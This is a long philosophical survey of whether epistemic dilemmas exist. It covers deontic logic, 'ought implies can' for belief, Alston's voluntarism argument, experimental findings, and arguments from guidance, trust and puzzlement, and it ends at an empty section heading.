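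Giving up "ought implies may" would make everyday arguments about what to believe harder to resolve. Suppose a friend tells you that you ought not to believe the weather forecast, and you show her that your evidence requires you to believe it. Normally that would settle the matter. If Hughes is right, your friend can accept everything you say and still maintain that you ought not to believe the forecast. You would also have to show that you are not in a dilemma.

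Agglomeration has had more critics. Williams, van Fraassen and Marcus rejected it to allow for moral dilemmas, and Hughes does the same for belief. Without it, line 3 of the explosion and ability arguments no longer follows. Hughes's example is a person who promises Jack to meet him but not Jill, and promises Jill to meet her but not Jack. Plausibly, this person ought to keep each promise. But it is hard even to make sense of a single requirement to meet Jack but not Jill and also to meet Jill but not Jack, since nothing would count as fulfilling it.

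The example isn't independent evidence against agglomeration, because it is an alleged dilemma. Someone who accepts agglomeration can say that making incompatible promises was wrong, and that the person now ought to keep one or the other. Hughes also appeals to the preface paradox, in which an author believes each claim in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. He infers a requirement to believe that all the claims are true from a requirement to believe each of them, but agglomeration alone doesn't justify that inference.

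Rejecting agglomeration helps dilemmists because it lets them keep "ought implies can" in its usual form. You can believe that your mug is in the dishwasher, and you can refrain from believing it, so you can meet each requirement on its own. An anti-dilemmist can respond with a stronger principle, that a person must be able to meet all their requirements together. This principle leads to a contradiction without agglomeration, but Hughes rejects the principle too.

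### Marcus's test for consistent rules

Norms that lead to dilemmas might seem inconsistent with each other even if the derivations fail, but they can meet Marcus's definition of consistency, which requires only one possible world in which nobody ever has to break any of them. The norms in the mug case pass this test, since in a world where evidence never misleads anyone, people who believe just what their evidence supports never believe anything false. The norms in the mathematician's case also pass, since there could be a world in which experts never mistake a valid proof for an invalid one. A rule that everyone must have an opinion about tomorrow's weather and a rule that nobody may have one would fail, because people could not obey both in any world.

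So a dilemmist can consistently endorse epistemic requirements that people sometimes cannot jointly satisfy. But the three derivations don't assume that the norms clash in every possible world. They begin with two requirements on one person in one situation, and they apply even if people in other situations could satisfy both. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* makes a similar point about defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' secrets and also be candid with the court. These duties conflict for a lawyer whose client has lied under oath, even if a lawyer could fulfil both in a possible world without perjury.

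Marcus's test is also very easy to pass. "Believe what your evidence supports" and "believe whatever your horoscope predicts" are consistent by her definition, because in some possible world the evidence always supports the horoscope's predictions. Passing the test is therefore almost no evidence that a proposed epistemic norm is genuine.

John Holbo uses ideal worlds to explain why the principles of deontic logic look compelling. He suggests that they hold only in such worlds but are useful advice in ours, because they encourage people with conflicting obligations to keep looking for a permissible option, even though there may not be one.

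### Repairing the logic

A dilemmist who rejects agglomeration without replacing it loses some ordinary inferences. Suppose you discover that your belief that your train leaves at noon is incompatible with your belief that the printed timetable is accurate. You ought to give up one of these beliefs, but you ought not to give up the one about the timetable, which is well supported. So you ought to give up your belief that the train leaves at noon. This inference combines two requirements and then draws a consequence from the combination, so it needs both agglomeration and closure.

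Clayton Littlejohn makes the general objection that dilemmists have to treat some plausible inferences as invalid, while a rival view, on which the conflicting norms involve different senses of "ought", can count them as valid.

Two logicians have developed systems that allow dilemmas and preserve more of these inferences. Lou Goble keeps agglomeration and weakens closure, so that a requirement to do A transmits to its consequences only if you are also permitted to do A. You are permitted to correct your belief about the train while keeping your belief about the timetable, so that inference is still valid. In the mug case, agglomeration still produces a requirement to believe and not believe the same thing. But no one is permitted to do the impossible, so it doesn't follow that you ought to shave your head. The drawback is that line 3 of the ability argument still holds. Anyone who accepts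 Goble's system has to say that people are sometimes required to do something logically impossible, and give up even the ordinary version of "ought implies can".

John Horty starts from default logic, which is designed for rules that apply unless something conflicts with them. You collect the demands that are in force and form the largest sets of them that someone could satisfy together. On the version that allows dilemmas, you ought to do whatever follows from at least one of these sets. The two demands about the train and the timetable are compatible, so they belong to the same set and the usual conclusion follows. For the mug there are two sets, one containing the demand to believe and the other the demand not to. You therefore ought to believe and ought not to, but since no set contains both demands, it doesn't follow that you ought to do everything.

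Both systems considerably weaken Littlejohn's objection about agglomeration and closure, since they restrict those principles only when requirements conflict. Neither can restore "ought implies may" while keeping duality, because no system can do so if it allows someone to be both required to believe something and required not to believe it.

### Requirements as ideals

Philosophers can also use the same machinery to argue against dilemmas. Knoks imagines that Sherlock Holmes correctly concludes from the clues in a manor house that the maid committed a murder. Holmes then learns from a reliable source that Professor Moriarty drugged his tea. In 95 per cent of detectives, the drug distorts the ability to assess evidence without their noticing. Holmes is among the 5 per cent who are immune, but he doesn't know it.

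Knoks supposes that Holmes's total evidence supports believing both that the maid did it and that his evidence does not support her guilt. If Holmes ought to believe what his evidence supports, he ought to hold both beliefs. But he also ought not to believe that the maid did it while believing that his evidence doesn't support this. He can meet any two of these three demands, but not all three. It follows that Holmes ought to believe that the maid did it and also ought not to believe it, given the standard principle that if you ought to do A, and you ought to do C if you do A, then you ought to do C.

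To avoid this result, Knoks treats the three demands as ideals, which have some force but can be overridden by others. As in Horty's system, he forms the largest sets of demands that Holmes could satisfy together. On his view, Holmes ought to do something, all things considered, only if it follows from every set. There are three sets, each containing two of the three demands, and all three require Holmes to have at least one of the two beliefs. He may believe only that the maid did it, believe only that his evidence doesn't support her guilt, or believe both. Each option falls short of one ideal, but Knoks says any of them would be "fully rational".

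Brink similarly holds that in a moral conflict that nothing can resolve, the only obligation is to do one thing or the other. This sounds right when someone can save either of two drowning people but not both, since few would say that the rescuer does wrong whichever person she saves. It is less natural for Holmes, because one of his three options is to believe that the maid did it while believing that his evidence doesn't support this, which strikes many people as clearly irrational. Knoks's account also allows the same person with the same evidence either to believe something or not to. Knoks accepts this, and points out that such cases are rare and that nobody minds if a donkey between two identical piles of hay chooses arbitrarily.

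Knoks also offers a version in which ideals have different weights, so that a heavier one can exclude a lighter one. If the murder was recorded on a security camera, Holmes should perhaps go on believing that the maid did it, but if the case against her depends on a long chain of reasoning, he should perhaps give up the belief. Knoks doesn't think the same ideal always outweighs the other, because then the other would hardly count as a requirement.

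When one ideal outweighs another, Knoks's account resembles overriding in *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, and it removes the dilemma to the same extent. Ties are harder to handle because all the demands survive the weighing, which makes them what Knoks calls "binding", so Holmes violates a binding demand whatever he does. If a requirement is something one has to satisfy to be faultless, Knoks can deny that this is a dilemma, since he thinks Holmes is fully rational anyway. But that judgment depends on his rule that an obligation has to follow from every set. Under Horty's other rule, that it has to follow from at least one set, the same three demands put Holmes in a dilemma.

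Knoks defends his choice by saying that Holmes satisfies as many demands as he can and violates as few as he can. This shows that Holmes has done as well as possible, but Christensen would accept that and still insist that Holmes's response is flawed. The two rules differ even more sharply in the mug case. If the demand to believe and the demand not to believe have equal weight, the only consequence they share is that you either believe that your mug is in the dishwasher or you don't. Knoks's rule therefore implies that you violate no all-things-considered obligation whichever you do, while Horty's implies that you violate one either way. Choosing between these rules on principle requires knowing whether people can be at fault for failing to do what they could not have done.

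## Whether "ought" implies "can" for belief

Whether people can be at fault for failing to do the impossible depends partly on what makes it impossible. Some combinations of attitudes are logically impossible, such as believing something and not believing it at the same time. Other attitudes are beyond a person's intellectual capacity. Nobody could believe a claim a million words long, because nobody could take it in. People can also lack voluntary control over attitudes they have the capacity for. Hughes notes that if someone offered him £100 to believe that the world is flat, he could not collect the money.

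The strength of the principle that ought implies can depends on which kind of "can" it refers to. If you can adopt an attitude at will, you have the intellectual capacity for it, and if you have the capacity, the attitude is logically possible. So anyone who thinks that people are required to believe only what they can believe at will must also think that nobody is required to do the logically impossible. But a philosopher can deny that anyone is ever required to believe and not believe the same thing, and still think that people are sometimes required to have attitudes they are unable to adopt.

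Applied to evidence, the principle is that a body of evidence cannot require an attitude, or a set of attitudes, that the person cannot have. The alleged dilemmas would violate it in different ways:

| Alleged dilemma | What would satisfy every requirement | Why the person can't do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The replica mug | Both believing and not believing that your mug is in the dishwasher | Logically impossible |
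| The mathematician | Both accepting and not accepting her theorem | Logically impossible |
| Turri's poll-taker | Neither believing, disbelieving, suspending judgment nor ignoring the question | Logically impossible |
| Odegard's runner | Believing that he will win without becoming overconfident | Beyond his capacity |
| Stereotyping | Using statistics about a group while giving each member's testimony its proper weight | Beyond many people's capacity |

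None of these cases depends on a lack of voluntary control. The mathematician may be psychologically unable to stop believing a theorem she has just proved, but even if she could adopt and drop beliefs at will, she couldn't both accept and not accept the theorem. Control matters more when someone offers you $100,000 to suspend judgment about a tree in your office. According to Hughes, Thomas Kelly has argued that it can't be practically rational to take the offer, because nobody can suspend judgment for the reason that it pays.

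### The argument from lack of control

If people were only subject to requirements that they could meet at will, there might be no epistemic dilemmas, but only because there would be hardly any requirements on belief. In "The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification" (1988), William Alston argued roughly as follows:

1. Someone is required, permitted or forbidden to believe something only if they have voluntary control over whether they believe it.
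2. People don't have enough voluntary control over their beliefs.
3. So beliefs are not, in general, required, permitted or forbidden.

Alston argued against the view that a belief is justified when the person holding it breaks no epistemic duty. Selim Berker's course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011) sets out how Alston defends the second premise by considering different kinds of control. You can raise your arm without doing anything else first, but you can't believe an obvious falsehood in that way, and Alston infers that you don't have this kind of control over obvious truths either. You can open a door by doing something else, such as turning the handle. The equivalent for belief would be to look for more evidence or think for longer. But this makes no difference to most of what people believe from seeing, remembering or inferring, and people almost never do it to arrive at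 a particular belief.

People might also control their beliefs slowly, as they control their weight. Someone who wanted to acquire a religious faith could seek the company of believers, avoid contrary evidence and, as a last resort, try hypnosis. Alston thinks such efforts succeed too rarely to count as control.

Berker finds a gap in Alston's argument about obvious truths. To have control over your belief that grass is green, you would need to be able to give it up, which is easier than believing that grass is not green. So being unable to believe that grass is not green doesn't show that you can't stop believing that it is. The criticism is fair, though few people looking at a lawn could suspend judgment about its colour either.

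His doubts about the first premise are more serious. The considerations that make it plausible also seem to support the principle that you have a reason to do something only if you can do it. If "can" means voluntary control, and people don't control their beliefs, then there are no reasons for belief, and even seeing a green lawn would give you no reason to believe it was green.

Most well-known replies to Alston accept that beliefs are largely involuntary. Perrine describes Alston's argument as combining that claim with a broadly voluntarist view of responsibility. One reply replaces the voluntarist view with the idea that beliefs need only be responsive to reasons. When you hear drops on the window, you can't choose whether to believe that it is raining. But you would change your mind if you looked out and saw a sprinkler, and on this reply that is enough for requirements to apply to your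 belief.

Richard Feldman, in "The Ethics of Belief" (2000), compares the "ought" of belief to the "oughts" that come with a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, and a teacher who can't is still failing to do what teachers ought to do. Feldman thinks people can't help being believers, so there is a right way for them to believe, whether or not they are able to believe that way.

Feldman and Conee use two examples to separate whether a belief is justified from whether the believer deserves praise or blame. Someone who walks into a lit room can't help believing that the lights are on and deserves no praise for it, but the belief is clearly justified. A paranoid man believes without evidence that he is being spied on, because he has an uncontrollable desire for special attention. He doesn't deserve blame, but his belief is unjustified.

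Alston could accept both verdicts and deny that the paranoid man has broken a requirement. A weak heart is also defective, but it hasn't violated any duty. Feldman and Conee reply in advance that we can appropriately speak of requirements wherever there is a standard for conduct, "whether it is voluntary or not". They use the word more loosely than Alston does. But if a requirement is something one must comply with to be rationally faultless, the paranoid man has broken one.

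Alston's argument is of little use to most anti-dilemmists. Someone who thinks that the mathematician should suspend judgment, or that she should stand by her proof, relies on requirements that would not exist if Alston were right. Hughes sets the argument aside for this reason, saying that he is addressing people who think that there are epistemic requirements.

### Requirements beyond a person's capacity

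An anti-dilemmist can reject Alston's first premise and still hold that requirements are limited by intellectual capacity. The main argument for this is adapted from one in ethics, which Peter Graham set out in 2011 without endorsing it. You are not morally required to end all suffering by snapping your fingers, but if you could, you would be. The obvious explanation is that nobody is required to do what they can't. Hughes constructs a parallel for belief:

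1. You are not rationally required to believe every logical consequence of what you know.
2. If you were able to know all these consequences, you would be rationally required to believe them.
3. The best explanation of 1 and 2 is that rationality never requires more than a person has the intellectual capacity to do.

The second premise needs some adjustment, because a person who could work out all the consequences might reasonably decide that doing so wasn't worth the time. Hughes therefore imagines a mind to which every consequence is as obvious as 1 + 1 = 2. If the conclusion is true, rationality also never requires the logically impossible, which seems to be a problem for dilemmists.

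Christopher Cherniak gave an example of how quickly a logical task can exceed human capacity. Suppose you check that your beliefs are consistent by using a truth table, which lists every way the claims could be true or false. One claim needs two lines, and each further independent claim doubles the number. For 138 independent beliefs, you would need 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41. A computer that checked a billion billion lines every second would take roughly 800,000 times the age of the universe to finish.

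Nobody is required to check all their beliefs for consistency with a truth table, though someone who could do it at a glance arguably would be, so the example fits the best-explanation argument. But your beliefs can be consistent even if you haven't checked them. Cherniak's calculation therefore counts against a requirement to check, but not against a requirement to be consistent. It also measures the difficulty of only one method. Someone can notice that two of her beliefs about train times conflict without drawing up a table.

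Feldman and Conee offer another explanation of why people are not required to believe all the consequences of what they know. There are infinitely many consequences, and ordinary evidence doesn't make it evident that all of them follow. So believing all of them would not fit anyone's evidence, and an evidentialist doesn't need to mention ability. The same explanation works for Hughes's second premise. A mind that found every consequence obvious would have different evidence from ours as well as greater abilities, so comparing it with ours doesn't show that ability makes the difference.

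A case that separates "ought" from "can" needs someone whose evidence clearly supports a claim they can't believe. Mizrahi, in *Does 'ought' imply 'can' from an epistemic point of view?* (2012), takes such a case from the film *The Next Three Days*. Lara is convicted of murder on the basis of fingerprints, an eyewitness, ballistics reports, DNA and a clear motive. Her husband John attended the trial but can't believe that she is a murderer. There are hints in the film that she is innocent, so Mizrahi stipulates that she is guilty in his version. Mizrahi concludes that John ought to believe that Lara is guilty even though he can't.

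Mizrahi considers the objection that John merely finds the truth hard to accept, like a woman who comes home to a burnt-out house and says "I don't believe it". He replies that she has no reason to doubt what she sees, whereas John has known his wife, Lara, for years and thinks she is incapable of murder. This reply invites another objection, that if John has reasons to doubt that Lara is guilty, perhaps he isn't required to believe it. Mizrahi answers that the forensic evidence is stronger, and that John gives his impression of Lara more weight than it deserves.

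That answer makes it less clear that John is unable to believe she is guilty. He has the general ability to form beliefs of this kind. Mizrahi says he lacks the specific ability to form this one while he is in doubt, but he is in doubt because he has weighed the evidence badly. In the same sense, someone who has added up a column of figures wrongly can't believe the correct total until she discovers her error. If such an inability cancelled a requirement, hardly anyone would ever break one by misjudging the evidence. So Mizrahi has a good case against a principle tied to a person's specific abilities at the time, but few philosophers should want to defend that version.

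His example doesn't affect a principle about general ability, and he seems to accept something like it himself. He imagines that someone implants a belief in extraterrestrial life in a person's brain. He thinks defenders of the principle would be right to say that she has no obligation to give up the belief, because she lacks even the general ability to do so.

Hughes describes a harder case for defenders of the principle, in which a person is so paranoid that they can't help reading every sign as proof that a shadowy organisation is after them. They can't do any better, but that hardly means they are doing nothing wrong epistemically. If this is right, it is hard to see why the implanted belief should be faultless.

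One way to handle the case of the paranoid is to limit requirements to what human beings in general can do. Most people can tell an ordinary parked car from a surveillance vehicle, so the paranoid is still subject to the requirement, but nobody can complete Cherniak's truth table, so nobody is required to. Paul Thagard proposed a similar limit for principles of inference. Such a limit would also help with stereotyping if normal human minds can't avoid both faults. But Feldman and Conee reject even this version because they think a standard can exceed normal human limits.

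### What non-philosophers say

Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri tested whether the ordinary concept of an obligation includes ability in four experiments on belief, published in *Inability and Obligation in Intellectual Evaluation* (2018). Participants attributed responsibilities to believe things, including things the person was unable to believe. They sometimes held people responsible for failing to form a true belief on the basis of good evidence, regardless of how serious the consequences were. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that having an intellectual responsibility doesn't conceptually entail being able to fulfil it.

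Buckwalter and Turri had already reached a similar conclusion about morality in *Inability and obligation in moral judgment* (2015). Across eight experiments, participants said that people had moral obligations they were unable to fulfil, whether the inability was temporary or permanent and regardless of how far it extended. Their judgments of blame, however, did depend on ability.

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa, in *Does ought imply can?* (2017), argue that the moral results are misleading. When participants hear that a man became unable to fulfil an obligation, they may agree that he is obligated because they want to acknowledge that he was obligated before. Once the researchers allowed for this, many participants indicated that they didn't think he was still obligated. The study doesn't directly challenge the experiments on belief, but a question about what someone ought to believe could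 be ambiguous in the same way.

Hughes also cites evidence that people's judgments about blame affect their judgments about obligation. In a 2016 study by Vladimir Chituc and colleagues, participants were more willing to say that someone ought to do the impossible if it was her own fault that she couldn't do it. Hughes thinks this helps to explain why "ought implies can" seems so compelling. In most alleged dilemmas the person isn't to blame for being unable to comply, so people are inclined to conclude that there was no requirement. The study may explain that reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction is wrong, because we would expect the same findings if blameless inability really did cancel a requirement.

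### Meeting each requirement and meeting them all

Suppose that all these objections fail and nobody is ever required to do something beyond their capacity. There might still be epistemic dilemmas. Hughes distinguishes two principles:

- **Individual:** if you ought to do A, then you can do A.
- **Joint:** if you ought to do A and you ought to do C, then you can do both A and C.

The joint principle applies in the same way to longer lists of requirements. The mug case violates only the joint principle.

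The individual principle doesn't imply the joint one, just as being able to see either of two films doesn't imply being able to see both when they start at the same time. The individual principle and agglomeration together would imply the joint one, but Hughes rejects agglomeration.

The individual principle is more useful against alleged dilemmas that arise from a single norm. Suppose you are required to be in some state that your evidence does not advise against. Turri's poll-taker can't meet this requirement, because his evidence advises against all four of his options, so the individual principle implies that he isn't subject to it. A dilemmist can reply that the poll-taker is subject to four separate prohibitions, each of which he can obey on its own. Whether the individual principle rules out the case therefore depends on how we count requirements, and it isn't clear what would make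 one way of counting correct.

Hughes thinks the best-explanation argument could support the joint principle directly only if there were a case in which a person can do each of several things but not all of them, is not required to do each, and would be required to do each if she could do them all. In his example, a medic in a war zone has 100 patients who are dying from a chemical attack, and only one dose of the cure. She can save any one of them, but it seems absurd to say that she is required to save each. If she had 100 doses, she would be required to save each of them.

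Hughes gives two reasons why this doesn't help the anti-dilemmist. With only two patients, he finds it much less absurd that the medic has an obligation to each, and the case becomes just like many alleged moral dilemmas. He also thinks nothing similar could happen with belief. Dilemmists claim that you should both believe something and not believe it, but nobody claims that you should take 100 incompatible attitudes towards it.

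But the example in Hughes's guide is closer to the medic's predicament than this suggests. Some consequences of your knowledge are too complicated for anyone to believe. You could believe any one of the rest, but not all of them. If you could see them all as clearly as 1 + 1 = 2, then by Hughes's second premise you would be required to believe each of them. As things are, it is implausible that you are required to believe each, since you would now be breaking an enormous number of requirements. Feldman and Conee describe the same structure when they say that a person may be unable to have all the beliefs that fit her evidence even if she could have any one of them. So if Hughes's example supports any version of "ought implies can", it also supports the joint version.

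This support is limited, however. Feldman and Conee's explanation in terms of evidence is still available, and although what you know has too many consequences for a finite mind to believe, those consequences don't conflict with each other. A dilemmist could accept that rationality never requires people to take on more beliefs than they can hold, and still think that it sometimes has incompatible requirements about a single belief.

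Other arguments for "ought implies can" have the same difficulty establishing the joint principle. Bart Streumer argues that if you are required to do something, you have a reason to do it, and that nobody has a reason to do what they can't. In the mug case, both requirements meet this condition, because you can believe and you can also refrain. Streumer's argument would establish the joint principle only if your two reasons combined into a reason to do both. Hughes shows that reasons don't always combine in this way. Fingerprints may give you a reason to believe that John stole some diamonds, and an eyewitness may give you a reason to believe that Jack did. But if you know that the thief acted alone, you have no reason to believe that they both did it.

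Robin McKenna suggested to Hughes that the argument might work for conclusive reasons, since you can't have a conclusive reason to believe something and another not to believe it. Hughes doubts that we understand conclusive reasons well enough to be confident that it does. Also, if a conclusive reason is one that settles what to believe, McKenna is right that two can't conflict, but a dilemmist will deny that every requirement comes with such a reason.

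An argument from fairness at least has the right form, because if it is unfair to require something impossible of a person, it seems equally unfair to impose two requirements that she can't meet together. David Copp argues along these lines that morality can't require the impossible, because morality can't be morally unfair. Hughes replies that it would be just as unfair to require something of people who are in no position to know about it, and he thinks any norm will sometimes do this. Even without that general claim, the reply works against anyone who accepts a requirement to believe only truths, because people who break this requirement usually have no way of knowing they have. But an anti-dilemmist who rejects that requirement and thinks people can always tell what their evidence supports could still use the argument.

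### How strong the principle has to be

Anti-dilemmists need the joint principle to rule out the mug, the mathematician's dilemma and Turri's case, but they need it only for logical possibility. They don't have to claim that people control their beliefs, or even that people have the capacity to believe whatever they ought to believe. So they can accept everything Feldman and Conee say about standards that people cannot meet. They can also agree that John ought to believe that Lara is guilty and that the paranoid ought not to believe in the shadowy organisation, since it is logically possible for each of them to comply. The experimental results are compatible with this position too, because a participant who thinks that people can have a responsibility to believe something they are unable to believe may still deny that anyone has a responsibility both to believe it and not to believe it.

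Odegard's runner and the stereotyping cases call for a stronger principle, that people must be able to meet all their requirements together. This is much harder to defend. If the paranoid can be at fault for a single belief he cannot avoid, it is hard to see why people should be excused when they cannot avoid having one of two faults.

The counterexamples don't refute the weaker principle, that nobody is subject to requirements that are logically impossible to meet together, but it has little independent support. Most of the arguments for "ought implies can" concern single requirements, and the example about the consequences of what you know has a plausible alternative explanation. Anti-dilemmists can still point out that it seems odd for someone to be at fault whatever she believes. But applied to a case like the mug, the principle is very close to the claim that there are no dilemmas, so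 someone who isn't already convinced of that claim has little reason to accept it.

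## Arguments from guidance, blame and the value of rationality

Other general arguments against dilemmas start from the purpose of epistemic requirements. That purpose might be to guide what people believe, to help them decide whom to trust, or to describe a way of thinking worth having. In each case, the anti-dilemmist argues that conflicting requirements could not serve the purpose. A further argument concerns the methods philosophers use to test proposed requirements.

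### Guidance

A theory on which you must believe that your mug is in the dishwasher, and also must not believe it, seems useless to anyone wondering what to believe. Daniel Greco and Susanna Rinard are among the philosophers who have used this kind of reasoning against dilemmas. The argument is short:

1. A correct theory of epistemic requirements gives people usable guidance about what to believe.
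2. A theory on which someone is both required to believe something and required not to believe it fails to give that person usable guidance.
3. So no correct theory has this consequence.

Hughes, in *Epistemology Without Guidance*, replies that no single standard of guidance makes both premises true, because every theory fails a strict standard and theories that allow dilemmas meet a loose one.

Suppose a diner who has never heard of the biblical ban on pork orders salmon. She complies with the ban, but it doesn't guide her. This suggests that a requirement guides you only if you act as you do partly because of it. On the strictest view, a theory should never require anything of you that you couldn't do for that reason. You would therefore always have to be able to comply with the theory's requirements. Hughes thinks you would also always have to be in a position to know about them, because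 a fact can't be your reason for doing something unless you know it.

Hughes argues that no theory can promise such knowledge, relying on Williamson's argument that, trivial cases aside, any condition can hold without people being able to recognise that it does. For example, someone whose opinions of job applicants depend on an unconscious prejudice is violating the requirement to be rational, but may be unable to discover this by reflection. Hughes adds that if ignorance often prevents requirements from guiding people anyway, a concern for guidance gives no reason to insist that people must always be able to comply.

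An objector could settle for a theory that guides people as often as possible. Stewart Cohen and Juan Comesaña complain that on a view like Hughes's, people would face dilemmas several times an hour. Hughes thinks this is an enormous underestimate, since people have billions of beliefs, most of which they never consciously consider. But he argues that the requirement to be rational also constantly fails to guide people, because unnoticed biases affect many of these beliefs. He also doubts that we could compare the rates of failure, since the basic norms of belief apply to all possible thinkers, including one he calls Blixa, who is prone to every kind of bias and can't detect any of them.

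This part of the reply is less convincing. An objector who cares about guidance presumably cares about guidance for people like us, and we sometimes notice that we are reasoning badly. But the owner of the replica mug could not discover that her belief is false just by checking her reasoning. Hughes has shown that rationality is an imperfect guide, but not that it is as poor a guide as truth.

Hughes holds that, on looser standards, any sane theory gives guidance, even in cases of conflict. The mug example suggests how. Someone who sincerely tries both to be rational and to believe only truths will look in the dishwasher and believe that her mug is there. The requirements conflict, but as far as she can tell, the same belief satisfies both. If she learned about the theft, believing that her mug is there would no longer be rational, and the conflict would disappear. So she never has to act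 on instructions she knows are contradictory.

Turri's poll-taker, by contrast, can know that all four of his options are forbidden. He can obey any one of the prohibitions, and do so because it is a prohibition, so taken one at a time they meet even the strict standard. But he still doesn't know what to do. Defenders of dilemmas can't reply here that people are often ignorant of their requirements, since he knows all of his. The guidance argument is therefore much stronger against dilemmas that people can recognise than against hidden ones like the mug.

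Christensen points out that if one option in a recognisable dilemma is less bad than the others, epistemologists can recommend it while admitting that it falls short. This doesn't help the poll-taker, whose options seem equally bad. But Christensen also questions the first premise. Some epistemologists want to give people advice on how to think, while others want to explain what makes a belief rational, and an explanation can be correct without being useful as advice. If the poll-taker really has no good option, a theory with that result is accurate about his situation.

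### Blame and the loss of trust

Williams and Marcus thought that guilt would follow either choice in a moral dilemma. Philosophers call this guilt "residue", and they also use the term for things such as justified resentment or an obligation to apologize. If unavoidable residue is the mark of a moral dilemma, epistemic dilemmas should have something similar. In most of the alleged cases it can't be guilt, because nobody should feel guilty about, for example, wrongly believing that a mug is in the dishwasher.

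Greco takes up this problem in a chapter of *Essays on Epistemic Dilemmas*. As Hughes reconstructs the argument, Greco suggests that epistemic blame consists in withdrawing trust from someone as a source of information, either partially or only on certain topics. A person would then be in an epistemic dilemma only if others should trust her less whatever she believes.

Greco combines this with a principle called Reflection, which says that your present beliefs should be a weighted guess about what you will believe in the future. If you know that you will probably get compelling evidence tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe, you should already be fairly confident today that it is. The principle needs exceptions, for instance if you expect someone to brainwash you overnight. The argument then runs as follows:

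1. Today you believe that vitamin C prevents the common cold, because Dylan says so and you regard her as reliable.
2. You know that tomorrow she will face an epistemic dilemma.
3. Whatever she believes then, you will blame her for it, which means that you will stop trusting her.
4. So you know that tomorrow you will think you have too little evidence to believe what she told you about vitamin C.
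5. Dylan hasn't done anything wrong yet, so today you still trust her and keep your belief.
6. Your belief today therefore fails to reflect what you know you will think tomorrow, which violates Reflection.

The argument's conclusion is that if Reflection is a requirement of rationality, Dylan can't face any such dilemma. Greco's own position is more cautious. Hughes presents him as denying that dilemmas exist, but says in a footnote that Greco is, strictly speaking, neutral and sceptical. According to Hughes's guide, Greco concludes that we don't yet have a good idea of what an epistemic dilemma would be.

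Hughes makes three objections. One is that step 5 is false, because people can withdraw trust in advance. Suppose you know that Dylan is about to watch an episode of InfoWars, an American conspiracy show, and that she will believe it. You can stop relying on her judgment before she watches it. Losing trust in someone isn't a punishment, so it can be appropriate in advance even though it may be wrong to punish people for things they haven't done yet. If your grandfather develops dementia, you will rely less on what he tells you without resenting him. Greco himself says that if you know someone would believe in homeopathy if she considered it, you already have reason not to rely on her about medicine.

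Hughes also objects that the argument would rule out every epistemic norm. Suppose you know that tomorrow Dylan will simply believe something against her evidence. You will then stop trusting her, but according to step 5 you can't do so yet, so you violate Reflection again. By the same reasoning, no one is required to believe what their evidence supports. The two objections complement each other, because the argument fails at step 5 if people can withdraw trust in advance, and it rules out every epistemic norm if they can't.

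The remaining objection is that we can't withdraw trust from creatures we could never have trusted. Nobody relies on an octopus or a lobster for information, but Hughes thinks that they too are subject to norms of knowledge and rationality, since they need to know about their surroundings to move around. This will only persuade people who agree that there are things a lobster ought to believe, and Hughes acknowledges that many epistemologists don't. To avoid doubts about real animals, he imagines an intelligent but asocial creature that can't trust or be trusted by anyone, and claims that it would still be subject to these norms.

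A simpler argument against dilemmas also appeals to loss of trust but doesn't involve Reflection. We trust people less when their mistakes show that they are unreliable. But if anyone in Dylan's position would have to break a requirement, her breaking one is no evidence of how reliable she is. Hughes accepts something like this about cases such as the mug. We should trust a person less if she refuses to believe what she plainly sees, but not if she believes it and is unlucky. By the test of trust, then, the mug is not a dilemma. Hughes concludes that the test is bad, because people can break an epistemic norm without leaving any residue.

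He also thinks that some cases would pass the test. In one, Jamie has such an inflated idea of his own attractiveness that he literally sees women's neutral expressions as flirtatious. If he believes what he sees, we shouldn't trust him about who is attracted to him. If he ignores what he sees for no reason, we shouldn't trust him about his surroundings in general, because someone who does that will also ignore accurate experiences. So we should trust him less either way, but it isn't clear that both responses break a requirement. We would also stop trusting a thermometer that gave false readings, even though thermometers aren't subject to requirements. Our distrust of Jamie when he believes his eyes may just be a response to his faulty vision.

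### Puzzlement

In *Conceptual Limitations, Puzzlement, and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Deigan (2023) agrees with Greco that dilemmists should look for an epistemic counterpart of guilt, but proposes puzzlement instead of loss of trust. For example, if you miscalculate and get a wildly implausible result, it is appropriate to be puzzled until you find the mistake, but not if your calculation is correct and fits with everything else you believe. Deigan suggests that puzzlement is appropriate only when someone has violated an epistemic requirement. If so, a person who should be puzzled whatever she believes is in a dilemma.

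Deigan thinks the best candidates are people who lack the concepts they need to make sense of their evidence. One example comes from a classic experiment in developmental psychology. A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. Suppose Sally comes back, looks in the basket, keeps searching, and is pleased when she finds the marble in the box. An adult will conclude that Sally wanted the marble and had a false belief about where it was. But on the traditional interpretation of the experiment, children under about four don't have the concept of a false belief.

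Francine is three, so she can't reach this conclusion. Sally didn't go straight to the box, so she can't have both wanted the marble and known where it was. But Sally was pleased to find it, which rules out her not wanting it. If Francine respects both pieces of evidence, she rules out every possibility she can think of, and her beliefs are inconsistent. Deigan supposes that Francine is required to respect each piece of evidence and to be consistent. She can meet any two of these three requirements but not all three, and it seems appropriate for her to be puzzled whichever she breaks. Giving up on the question might make the feeling go away, but Deigan thinks it would be appropriate for her to be puzzled again whenever she came back to it.

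People also seem to be puzzled when nothing has gone wrong in their thinking. Greco suggested a case to Deigan in which Henrietta throws a cupful of sand into the air and, by pure coincidence, it lands in the shape of a smiley face. She looks for an explanation, can't find one, and is very puzzled, though she doesn't seem to have broken any requirement. Deigan replies that her puzzlement is justified, because she reasonably thinks she is missing an explanation, but not appropriate, because there isn't one. Similarly, you might be justified in being angry with someone if a reliable source tells you they insulted you, but your anger isn't appropriate if they didn't.

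That deals with Henrietta's case, but not with ordinary unsolved problems. A scientist may be puzzled for years by a surprising result that has an explanation she hasn't found. Deigan suggests that she might be violating a norm that requires people wondering about a question to be able to think of at least one answer they haven't ruled out. An anti-dilemmist has little reason to accept this norm, because the scientist may have done everything right. It seems more natural to say that her puzzlement shows she has something left to understand.

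Anti-dilemmists can also say that what counts as evidence for someone depends on which concepts they have, so Sally's behaviour doesn't rule out as much for Francine as it does for an adult. Deigan accepts that this view is reasonable and doesn't claim to have a decisive case for dilemmas, only one about as good as the argument from guilt is in ethics. Even if Deigan's argument succeeded, it would give little support to the better-known examples because, as Hughes points out, people in cases like the mug have nothing to be puzzled about.

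### The value of being rational

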